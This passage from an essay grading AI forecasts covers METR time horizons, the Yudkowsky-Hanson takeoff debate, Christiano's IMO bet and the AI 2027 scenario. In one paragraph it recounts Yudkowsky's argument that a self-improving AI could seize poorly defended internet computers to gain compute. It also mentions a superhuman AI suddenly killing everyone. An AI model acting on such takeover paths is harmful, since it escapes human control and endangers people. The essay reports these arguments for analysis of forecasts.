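chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)<sup>*b*</sup>)

When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to the AI working alone for two hours. AI systems usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do.

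The table's results up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used an enlarged set of 228 tasks, and the last two come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
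| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours |

### Seven months or four

The horizon doubled about every seven months until 2024 and has doubled about every four months since. The growth over two years, or 24 months, is 2 raised to the number of doublings:

- Doubling every seven months gives 24 ÷ 7 ≈ 3.4 doublings, or about 11-fold growth.
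- Doubling every four months gives 24 ÷ 4 = 6 doublings, or 64-fold growth.

A forecaster who extended the seven-month trend for two years from mid-2024 would therefore have predicted a horizon about one sixth as long as another who knew the pace was about to change. Even the faster rate is uncertain. In January 2026, METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023, but 89 days for models since 2024. At the 89-day rate, the horizon would grow about 300-fold in two years. The estimate also depends on the tasks used, and METR's older set gave a doubling time of 165 days since 2023.

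Cotra's own judgment did no better than extending the trend line. In mid-January 2026 she forecast where the software time horizon would be by the end of the year. She wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that by early March the forecast already looked clearly too cautious.

By then the test had too few long tasks. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and only five of the 228 tasks take people that long. The 95% interval for Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest. Metavert reports that reviewers threw out at least 16% of the runs first counted as successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

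The newest models have no reliable time horizon, so some forecasters estimate one from the *Epoch Capabilities Index*. Epoch AI combines models' results on about 40 tests on a single scale, so that a model tested on mathematics and another tested on programming can be compared through the tests they share. The index covers far more than software, but its points have no everyday meaning. Wiblin estimates that the index's growth sped up two to three times in 2024, more than Epoch estimates, but he adds that other ways of reading the data show a smaller jump.

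The pace may have increased again. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress on the index has been about twice as fast since October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. In both cases the older trend forecast too little progress. The people who extended trend lines were right that progress would continue, but they could not have known from the lines when it would speed up.

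### How much the cautions change the date

The usual objections to the time horizon are easier to weigh as delays to a forecast. If the horizon doubles every four months, a correction that shortens it by a constant factor delays the forecast date by four months for each halving.

The people METR uses for comparison come to each task with no experience of the code, much like new contractors. Wiblin thinks someone who works on the same software every day could sometimes finish in a tenth of the time. If that were true of every task, the horizon measured against experienced staff would be a tenth as long. That is 3.3 halvings, which would delay a forecast by about 13 months.

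METR's measurements of how long people take to do the tasks are also noisy. In March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for this might cut the leading models' 50% horizons by around 30%, though the cut could be anywhere from nothing to 60%. A 30% cut would set the trend back by only about two months.

A 50% success rate is too low for most jobs. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on a third and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying can solve the mixed cases, but not the tasks it always fails. METR reports that horizons at 80% success are shorter but have grown at a very similar rate, so requiring more reliability on these tasks makes the forecast date later without changing the growth rate.

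The hardest problem to correct for is that the tasks are tidy. METR chose software, machine-learning and security tasks with clear instructions and results that a program can check. Companies can train AI very effectively on such tasks because each attempt can be scored automatically. In METR's early data, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that progress on checkable tasks was still exponential, but that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. At designing new AI tests, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar".

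In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) used data from OpenAI and Google to compare the trend lines with the companies' internal results. Naam calculated that the time horizons estimated from Epoch's index were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's, both at 80% success. Naam also calculated that the index implied an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026. That was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, which would therefore be about 12 minutes.

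The 26.7-hour figure is itself an extrapolation, because METR had not measured most of these models. Staff also give AI models work that depends on knowledge of the company, which METR's tasks avoid, so some of the gap probably reflects missing context rather than missing ability. Even so, a 33-fold gap is about five doublings of the time horizon, or 20 months of progress at the current pace. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. If that continues, the delay will keep growing, so a fixed correction will not be enough.

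### Which point on the line is AGI?

Even if the trend continues exactly, a forecaster still has to choose the horizon that counts as human-level, and the measurements don't help with that choice. The table starts from a horizon of 16 hours in April 2026.

| Horizon chosen | Doubling every seven months | Doubling every four months |
|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | Spring 2028 | Mid-2027 |
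| A working year (2,000 hours) | Spring 2030 | Summer 2028 |

The dates differ by about three years, even though every cell uses the same starting point and assumes steady growth. The table includes the slower trend because the faster one may not last. 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation that produces Wiblin's podcast, points out that the AI industry has grown partly by taking chips, electricity and technical staff from the rest of the economy. At current rates, the industry would be using a large share of all three by about 2032, and training a single model might cost a trillion dollars or more.

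Time horizons on software tasks don't cover everything people mean by AGI. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If horizons double every four months, they take about 13 months to grow tenfold, so two kinds of task whose horizons differ by a factor of 1,000 would reach the same horizon more than three years apart. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) notes that people have used METR's chart to argue that AGI is close, although the chart does not measure how many jobs AI could take over.

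High scores on tests have also been a poor guide to whether a model can replace a particular worker. In November 2026 Epoch tried six models on real tasks from its staff's work. They included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's own index. But Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of employees. Epoch's work is research and analysis, so the result bears directly on Aschenbrenner's standard.

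Aschenbrenner's forecast has the advantage of naming both a level of capability and a year. Based on what it had seen by 23 September, METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a "substantial step" forward on checkable tasks but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report that forecasters at the AI Futures Project, who had used time horizons in their earlier model, now expect an AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, which would make Aschenbrenner's date correct.

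## Sudden or gradual takeoff: Yudkowsky, Hanson and Christiano

The trend lines behind the scaling forecasts come from years when people did most of the research. An older theory of what happens once machines take over that work is mainly about takeoff.

The mathematician and cryptologist I. J. Good gave the classic version of this argument in 1965. He defined an *ultraintelligent machine* as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better ones. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

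Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that this argument implicitly assumes machines can repeat the design process, with the first building the second and the second building the third. Even if they can, the process can continue without an explosion if each improvement is much harder to find than the one before.

### Dates from Good and Vinge

Good dated the event several times, and Muehlhauser traced the dates to their sources.

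| Written | Forecast | Date | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A really useful artificial brain, if anyone builds one within 100 years | 1972 to 1989 | Failed |
| 1962 | An explosive development in science, for about $500 million | 1978 | Failed |
| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, "more probable than not" | By 2000 | Failed |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994, give or take ten years | Failed |

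Between 1962 and 1970 the date moved 16 years later, so it retreated two years for every year that passed.

Good supported the 1978 date with an argument from evolution. A human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, but its ancestors had human form for only about a million of them. Good inferred that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's latent intelligence would then cost many times more, and one with a baby Newton's only a small percentage more than that. AI developed in a different order, with programs proving theorems and holding conversations while robots still could not get around as well as a lizard.

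The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularized the idea as the Singularity. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave calendar years because a critic had noticed that AI enthusiasts had spent thirty years promising results within thirty years.

Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: AI, computer networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and improvements to human biology. The variety made him more confident. But he based his date largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, on which the first three routes depended, so it had much the same support as Moravec's and Kurzweil's dates. He also relied on Good's loop, expecting runaway progress once superhuman minds drove it. He thought the human era might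 end within a month or two of the first such mind, or even a day or two.

Vinge (2005) later separated a *soft takeoff*, which takes years and may have no clear beginning or end, from a *hard takeoff*, which takes perhaps less than 100 hours and has no obvious precursors. He saw many reasons for hope in a soft takeoff and very few in a hard one. He also wrote that the whole forecast could fail if the effectiveness of software rose only with the logarithm of the hardware's power, so that each tenfold improvement in computers brought the same small gain. Scaling laws show that something like this is true of language models, but progress has continued because companies have increased computation exponentially.

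Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, kept the 2005–2030 window. The early end held, and the late end is open for four more years.

### What Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about

In late 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson argued about Good's loop in a long series of blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook* contains the posts, a transcript of their 2011 in-person debate and a 2013 technical report by Yudkowsky.

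Yudkowsky expected AI to "go FOOM", meaning that one system would improve so fast, over weeks or hours, that it could soon produce advances that would take people decades. He thought a small team might start the process with about ten new insights, or perhaps only one or two important ones. He had a practical interest in the question because the Singularity Institute, where he worked, had sought money to build a self-improving AI. Neither he nor Hanson claimed to know the date. "I don't know which decade and you don't know either," Yudkowsky said.

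Yudkowsky's main argument was that an AI able to rewrite its own methods would use every gain to help make the next one. He compared this to compound interest. A bond that pays a fixed sum each year earns money at a steady rate, but if its owner reinvests the payments, the total grows exponentially. Human researchers lack this kind of feedback because their brains stay about the same from one decade to the next.

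A simple equation shows what is at stake. Let *y* be the AI's ability, measured from a starting level of 1, and let *t* be time in years:

d*y*/d*t* = *y*<sup>*k*</sup>

The exponent *k* measures how much today's ability speeds up the next improvement, after allowing for improvements getting harder to find.

| *k* | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Ability is 36 times higher after ten years, and each doubling takes longer than the last |
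| 1 | Ability is about 22,000 times higher after ten years, with steady doublings |
| 1.5 | Ability becomes infinite after two years, so the equation stops making sense |

Yudkowsky argued that such a loop would almost certainly either fizzle or explode, because a smooth takeoff would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. The table only partly supports this. Steady exponential growth does need *k* to be exactly 1, but any value between 0 and 1 gives growth that slows but continues for a long time, which is neither a fizzle nor an explosion. Nobody knew the value of *k* in 2008. Yudkowsky thought no equation could predict the course of a takeoff, because a real one would include jumps and bottlenecks, and he made only qualitative predictions.

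Yudkowsky also expected jumps because an AI that was improving too slowly to matter might rent many computers, or take over poorly defended ones on the internet, and so gain enough computing power for its self-improvement to take off. He compared this to adding uranium to a pile until it goes critical. He also argued from human evolution that a few final changes to a mind might have enormous effects, since people and chimpanzees are close relatives with similar brain anatomy, yet only people build technology. He called this evidence light, because millions of years separate the two species and many small changes could have added up.

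Hanson agreed that machine intelligence would make the economy grow far faster than it does now, but he disputed that one project could get far ahead of everyone else. In his view, most useful tools depend on thousands of small improvements by a large community, and big insights are rare. He thought modern people's advantage over their ancestors came mainly from accumulated knowledge, which he called *content*, and he expected AI to need a great deal of it too. In a passage of *The Age of Em* that Muehlhauser quotes, he wrote that the idea of a lone AI secretly redesigning itself and taking over the world looked like "a super-villain comic book plot".

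Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about method. Hanson wanted to use only ideas that had already predicted things successfully, such as those from economics, because people easily mistake a story that fits the past for one that can predict the future. Yudkowsky reasoned from evolution and brains, and argued that a self-improving AI would be too unlike anything in economic history for economic trends to apply.

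### Grading the side predictions

The explosion itself has not happened, but the two men also disagreed about matters that events have since tested.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Grades by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc a good route to AI? | No | Yes, and serious projects would probably import its knowledge | Yudkowsky held, Hanson failed |
| Will brain emulations come before other AI? | No | Slightly more likely than not | Open, with the evidence heavily favouring Yudkowsky |
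| How much does computing power matter? | Much less than algorithms | A great deal | Yudkowsky failed, Hanson partly held |
| Will improvements spread between projects? | Mostly not | Yes | Yudkowsky failed, Hanson held |
| Can AIs share what they have learned? | Only with great difficulty | Yes, as designs become more alike | Yudkowsky failed, Hanson partly held |
| What makes an AI general? | A few deep insights | A large stock of knowledge and many small innovations | Both partly held |

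Yudkowsky proposed testing programs like Cyc by replacing every English name in them with a random label and seeing what they could still do. Deep Blue would play chess just as well, but he thought Cyc would be left with little beyond counting and simple logic, because its facts about the world depended on the names. Hanson retreated slightly in 2011, conceding that Cyc might have too little content or the wrong kind.

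Yudkowsky was most wrong about computing power. In 2008 he estimated that a mind about as smart as a person's could probably run on a desktop computer of that year, and perhaps on one from 1996. Hanson wrote that AI succeeds when cheaper hardware lets people apply old methods "more vigorously", which fairly describes the following decade. A 2009 PC with two high-end graphics cards would have needed about 950 years to train GPT-3.

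Hanson's view held only partly, because better methods have contributed nearly as much as extra computation to recent growth in effective compute. Yudkowsky's claim fares better if it is read as one about what is possible. He has since blamed the need for so much computation on the limits of the researchers rather than on any basic fact about computer science. That may be true, but it would not have helped anyone predict what researchers would do.

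Hanson based his forecast about sharing on the history of technology. New inventions such as cars began in many forms before manufacturers converged on one. In 2008, AI projects used such different designs that Yudkowsky could hardly imagine two of them exchanging anything. AI projects have since converged on neural networks, and largely on the transformer, so an improvement to one company's text model may well help another's image or speech model.

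Sharing what a particular AI has learned is harder. Yudkowsky predicted that if two AIs learned about apples separately, their thoughts would be "written in a different language". Researchers can merge two networks by averaging their internal settings, but this generally works only if both were developed from the same partly trained network. Companies still train most large models from scratch. But distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger one's outputs, works even if the two have nothing in common internally.

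The speed of takeoff determines how much this matters. If takeoff lasts years, the leaders' few months' head start over open models means little, and many companies will go through it together, as Hanson expected. If it lasts weeks, the leader could finish before anyone else began, even though methods spread quickly by ordinary standards. So Hanson's success in predicting that methods would be shared doesn't settle the argument about a local explosion.

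### How each man reads the record

Yudkowsky thinks events have favoured him over Hanson. He wrote that reality had proved to be "way to the further Eliezer side of Eliezer" on the spectrum between them. He was surprised that a system with such a simple design could handle many subjects. He recalls telling Hanson that people can design cars without a part of the brain for car design, and says that Hanson's view did not allow for something like GPT-3.

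The car example doesn't seem to be in the published debate. Yudkowsky did argue there that humanlike ability in a field such as biology research would need a general mind that could learn many other jobs. That argument looks good in hindsight, since the most capable systems are general. But it was about breadth, and he said much less about whether the design would be simple.

Yudkowsky's other favourite example is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that in 2017 learned to play Go better than any person without studying human games. He saw this as proof that a good learner is not held back by lacking human knowledge. Hanson called it very weak evidence, because his theory had always allowed narrow tools to improve quickly. Language models are a better test of general ability. Their developers train them on a large share of everything people have written, which fits Hanson's emphasis on content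 well. It does not fit his expectation that people would have to enter that content by hand.

Yudkowsky has also moved closer to his opponents in how he pictures the years before takeoff. In 2008 he expected rapid gains to require self-improvement, but capabilities have since risen a great deal without it. He now finds it more plausible that AI could stay for a while at a level that is roughly human, or better in some ways, before any explosion begins.

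Hanson's view has changed less. According to Hanania's *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, he still thinks it highly unlikely that a fast takeoff will end the world. In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), Hanson argued that a local explosion needs three things, each quite rare: a very large sudden advance, a technology that improves abilities across the board, and a project that keeps it secret for a long time.

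A reader objected that the first two conditions go together, because a system able to improve itself would produce sudden advances. If each condition has a 10% chance and all three are independent, the chance of all three occurring together is one in a thousand. If the first always brings the second and only the third is independent, the chance is one in a hundred. Hanson's three conditions describe past technologies well, but the dispute was about whether AI will resemble those technologies.

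### Christiano's gradual view

Hanson had expected brain emulations to drive the takeoff, so his version of gradualism became somewhat less relevant as machine learning advanced faster than emulation. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes how Paul Christiano then became the leading gradualist, revisiting Hanson's arguments in a 2018 post called *Takeoff Speeds*. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

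Christiano reasoned that before anyone builds an AI that is superb at research, someone will build one that is fairly good at it. Companies will already be using that AI, and investors will already be paying for the next one, so the world will have been changing quickly for years by the time the superb version arrives. He did not accept the lesson Yudkowsky drew from chimpanzees, because evolution was not selecting them for skill with technology, whereas AI companies work hard on every useful ability.

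Christiano made this testable by predicting that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with a recent rate of about 3%, at which doubling takes 23 years. On Christiano's view, growth would pass through rates like 19% before reaching 100%.

Yudkowsky mainly expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until a superhuman AI suddenly killed everyone, so dramatic growth would never appear in the statistics. This made a bet between them very hard to arrange. Christiano gave a better than 25% chance that automation would make the economy grow by more than 10% a year for four years in a row before 2045. But Yudkowsky could not collect on such a bet until the end of the world was close or 2045 arrived.

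### The bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

In late 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for a disagreement that would resolve sooner, and found one about the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for school students with six problems worth seven points each. The question was whether an AI built before the contest would win a gold medal under its time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. In February 2022 Christiano published the forecasts, which were below 8% for himself and above 16% for Yudkowsky. Christiano also gave less than 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem.

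Christiano proposed to settle up in *bits*, where one bit is a factor of two in how much weight an observer gives to each person's judgment. If an event happens, the weights shift by the ratio of the probabilities the two people gave it:

- If an AI won gold, the ratio would be 16 ÷ 8 = 2, so Yudkowsky would gain one bit.
- If none did, the ratio would be 92 ÷ 84 ≈ 1.1, so Christiano would gain about an eighth of a bit.

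Someone who trusted the two equally beforehand would afterwards trust Yudkowsky twice as much as the other. Someone who had given his judgment 20% of the weight would raise that to 33%.

In July 2025, experimental language models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold, so Yudkowsky gained the bit. Neither forecast was good, with Brier scores of about 0.71 for Yudkowsky and 0.85 for Christiano, against 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. The superforecasters in a 2022 tournament thought gold by 2025 even less likely. Neither model solved the sixth and hardest problem, so Christiano's forecast about that problem did well.

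Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medals revealed little about new abilities because of that year's mix of problems. Evan Chen, who coaches the American team, rates problems on a scale that runs up to 50. The five problems the models solved were rated between 5 and 25, and the sixth was rated 50, a level only two other problems had reached since 2000. An ordinary contest has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. Google had already announced in May that a model had solved a problem rated 30, and its AlphaProof system had solved one rated 40 in 2024. The 2025 contest therefore contained almost nothing between what AI could already do and what it had no realistic chance of doing.

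Epoch AI did find one real advance, in reliability. With a single attempt at each problem, the models wrote five proofs in ordinary language without a logical gap, although no program can check such proofs automatically.

Epoch's argument weakens the medals as evidence of a leap in July 2025, but it has little bearing on the bet, because the forecasts were made in early 2022. An ability that existed by the spring of 2025 still arrived sooner than Christiano expected. He had allowed in his 8% for a gold medal decided by luck, since some years' problems suit machines.

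The result is much weaker evidence about takeoff. Christiano had written that an Olympiad win might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, and his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, with smaller changes if the AI could not solve the hardest problems. Each full change would roughly double the odds, which is about one bit of evidence. But AlphaProof had scored 28 points in 2024, taking longer than contestants are allowed, and the next year's models scored 35. Progress that was faster than expected but came in steps like these fits an early, gradual takeoff about as well as a sudden one.

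A factor of two is only one bit of evidence. Christiano also agreed with a reader's objection that even this was too large a change in trust after one event, because neither man had studied the question carefully.

### What stays untested

Most of the disputed claims concern the period after AI does most AI research, and that period had not clearly begun by December 2026.

| Claim | State of the evidence in December 2026 | Grade |
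|---|---|---|
| Vinge: greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Superhuman in some fields, but not in general | Open |
| Yudkowsky: takeoff takes weeks or hours | No takeoff yet | Open |
| Yudkowsky: a small team with new insights starts it | The leading systems come from companies that spend billions on computation | Open, with evidence against |
| Hanson: the whole economy takes off together | Methods spread quickly, but no takeoff yet | Open |
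| Christiano: output doubles in four years before it doubles in one | World output is growing nowhere near 19% a year | Open |

Whether recursive self-improvement has started depends partly on the definition. Yudkowsky meant an AI that rewrites its own algorithms. Forethought uses the term for everything from the stage at which people still do almost all the work to the stage at which AI does most of it. In that broad sense it is under way, since AI already writes most of the code at leading companies, though the size of the resulting speed-up is disputed. The important unknown is still *k*, the strength of the feedback. Years in which people made the main research decisions are weak evidence of what *k* will be once AI makes them.

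The smooth growth of AI abilities so far is weaker evidence for a gradual takeoff than it may seem, because Yudkowsky's theory also allows for steady progress until an AI can do AI theory as well as the people who work on it. He places the jump at that point. Christiano's theory is easier to refute, since a sudden one-year doubling of economic output would contradict it. But economic statistics appear months late, so if takeoff lasted only weeks, they would arrive too late to be useful.

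## AI 2027 and forecasts that AI will automate its own research

Good and Yudkowsky argued that self-improving machines would bring an explosion, but neither described the stages in enough detail for anyone to check them. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) attempts to do this. Published in April 2025, it follows AI from that spring's coding tools to machines far beyond human ability at the end of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, and Scott Alexander is the blogger who later analysed the audit of Cotra's forecast. Co-author Eli Lifland explained in a podcast interview that the team had found no good scenarios that played events all the way through (AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026).

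### How the loop works

The scenario centres on an invented company, OpenBrain, which trains its AI above all to speed up its own research. The loop has four stages:

1. In late 2025 OpenBrain has a model that is good at many things and especially helpful with AI research. By the end of 2026, AI makes the company's work on algorithms go 1.9 times as fast.
2. Around the start of 2027, AI can do all of the company's programming.
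3. AI then takes over the rest of the research, including the choice of which experiments are worth running, a skill researchers call *research taste*.
4. By the end of 2027 OpenBrain has *superintelligence*, AI much better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Each stage shortens the next, because better AI does more of the work of building its successor. The loop therefore depends on *uplift*, how many times faster people work when they use AI.

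AI 2027 draws on trend extrapolations, wargames, expert comments, experience at OpenAI and its authors' earlier forecasts. Its dates come from numerical models that extend the trend in time horizons until AI could replace programmers, forecast how fast computing power would grow, and estimate how much each new ability would speed up research. Despite this range of evidence, AI 2027 is a single-theory forecast, because without the feedback loop of AI speeding up AI research, the evidence would support only steadily better coding tools and give no basis for predicting superintelligence a year after automated programming.

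AI 2027's title misled some readers about the date. In November 2025 the team added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. The most likely year can be earlier than the median because such forecasts have a long tail of late dates. When the scenario came out, Lifland's median for an AI that outperforms the best programmers was 2030, and the team's model gave December 2028.

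### Grading the first year

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project, the team behind AI 2027, reported that the quantities it could measure had moved at about 65% of the pace it predicted for 2025 (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026). For example, the scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best real score was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13, or about a fifth of the predicted pace.

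Averaging by category put progress at 58 to 66% of the pace AI 2027 predicted. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gave 75%, but seven of them concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. The authors chose the category average, which was less flattering. They had also published a graph with an error in it. AI's time horizon at 80% success was advancing at 66% of the pace shown by the erroneous line, but at 104% of the pace implied by a typical run of their model.

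In July Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) added a note to the grading that raised the overall figure to about 75%, and in August the team put it at 70 to 90%. Part of the rise may be because the August grading dropped the older predictions, including the test scores for mid-2025.

| Prediction in AI 2027 | What happened | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score of 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Failed |
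| Leading company's revenue of $18 billion a year in late 2025 | OpenAI reached about $20 billion | Held |
| A company valued at $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached that in October | Partly held |
| Computer-using assistants appear in mid-2025 but struggle to attract users | They did both | Held |
| Rivals trail the leading company by 3 to 9 months | The top American companies were 0 to 2 months apart | Failed |
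| Chinese models about six months behind in mid-2026 | About four months on Epoch AI's index | Held |
| China pools its companies' AI research by mid-2026 | No sign of it | Failed |
| Public attention to AI rises | The survey the authors had chosen showed no increase | Failed |

AI 2027 was furthest off on public attention to AI, according to its authors. They wondered whether the survey they had used was a poor measure, since AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year before. A reader replied that people who work on AI meet an unusual sample of the public, and that the survey deserved more trust than the authors' impressions.

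The miss that matters most for the theory is in uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up AI research, because the predicted feedback loop depends on it. In February uplift was behind schedule, mainly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. By their own figures, it had reached only about 17% of what they had predicted. One critic objected that the 65% average hid this, since much of it came from test scores and data centre construction. The objection is fair for the period it covers, because revenue and chips can be nearly on schedule when AI has hardly begun to speed up its own research.

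### Turning a pace into a date

The team also uses its pace figure as a forecasting method. It treats the scenario as a film and works out when each scene will arrive if reality plays it more slowly:

months needed = months in the scenario ÷ pace

From April 2025 to the start of 2027 is 21 months, and to the end of the year about 33.

| Pace | Full automation of coding | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
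| 100% | January 2027 | End of 2027 |
| 75% | August 2027 | End of 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 60% | March 2028 | Late 2029 |

The results agree with the team's own dates for automated coding, which are mid-2027 at 75% and early 2028 at 60%. In February the team also allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the two dates at 65% to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

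The method is transparent, but it assumes that later events in the scenario will unfold at the same pace as the earlier ones. Progress should speed up if AI can take over more and more of the research, and slow down if research runs into a bottleneck. The pace of 2025 is not much evidence of which will happen.

### Four revisions in a year

The AI Futures Project's main forecasts come from a separate model, the *AI Futures Model*, released in December 2025. It put full automation of coding about three to five years later than its predecessor did, largely because the team had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. The milestone is an *automated coder*, an AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to code. A *superhuman AI researcher* is the same idea applied to the whole research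 staff.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | Later than Kokotajlo's |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, gave four reasons for the April change. METR had released a new version of its time-horizon test, and new models had come out. The forecasters also now thought the horizon was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months, rather than every 5.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at 80% success, from three years of work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. A threefold cut is about 1.6 doublings, so at four months each it brings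 the date forward by about six months. His median had moved by about eighteen months, so roughly a third of the change came from his revised judgment of the required horizon, which nobody can measure.

### Three methods that agreed

In August the team added two more ways to date the automated coder, one from uplift and one from revenue. The revenue method starts from the fact that the leading company's revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and asks how much a company with an automated coder would earn. The uplift method is simpler to follow. It assumes that the gain from AI, meaning uplift minus one, doubles at a steady rate until it reaches the level of an automated coder, which Kokotajlo put at 20 times:

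doublings needed = log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (current uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2 and a doubling time of five months. The gain must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table, which counts from August 2026, shows that the result is sensitive to the starting point.

| Current uplift | Where the figure comes from | Doubling time | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|---|
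| 1.04 | Low end of a METR trial | 5 months | Spring 2030 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's estimate | 5 months | Spring 2028 |
| 4 | Anthropic staff survey, April 2026 | 3.5 months | Spring 2027 |

Kokotajlo said that all three methods independently gave basically the same answer. This struck him, and he took it as some reason for more confidence. He had guessed the inputs before he calculated the dates.

The methods are less independent than that suggests. The same few people chose the inputs for all three, and they already had views about the date. They acknowledged that this might have biased them unconsciously, and Lifland had seen the results of a simplified uplift calculation before he settled on his own figures. Each method also estimates the effective compute an automated coder needs, then uses the same forecast of effective compute to turn that estimate into a date. An error in the forecast would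 therefore shift all three dates together, as it would have with Cotra's six anchors.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) shows how much a forecast can vary with its inputs. The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and changing only the one that sets whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier can move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has eight parameters and predicts 99% automation of AI research in about 2032. The simpler model is easier to examine, but it is not clearly more accurate, because neither model can be tested against many past cases.

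### Measuring uplift

At first, the best-controlled evidence on uplift went against the theory. In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced open-source programmers did some tasks with AI tools and some without. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the programmers believed afterwards that the tools had made them about 20% faster.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a follow-up in which newer AI tools did speed programmers up, by a few per cent to about 20% on the raw data. METR thinks the true speedup was larger, because some programmers refused to take part or held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. The method had also become unreliable because other programmers now run several AI agents at once on different tasks, which makes the time spent on any one task hard to interpret.

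Staff surveys give much larger numbers. Anthropic's employees reported an average coding uplift of 1.25, and seven months later they reported 4. In October 2026, they used emoji reactions in an office chat to report how much the newest model sped up their work, and the figure reached 12. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of an earlier survey, citing its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Participants in the 2025 trial were wrong even about whether AI had helped, which is another reason for caution. But bias in self-reports would have to grow very quickly to explain all of the rise from 1.25 to 12.

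### METR's assessment of Anthropic

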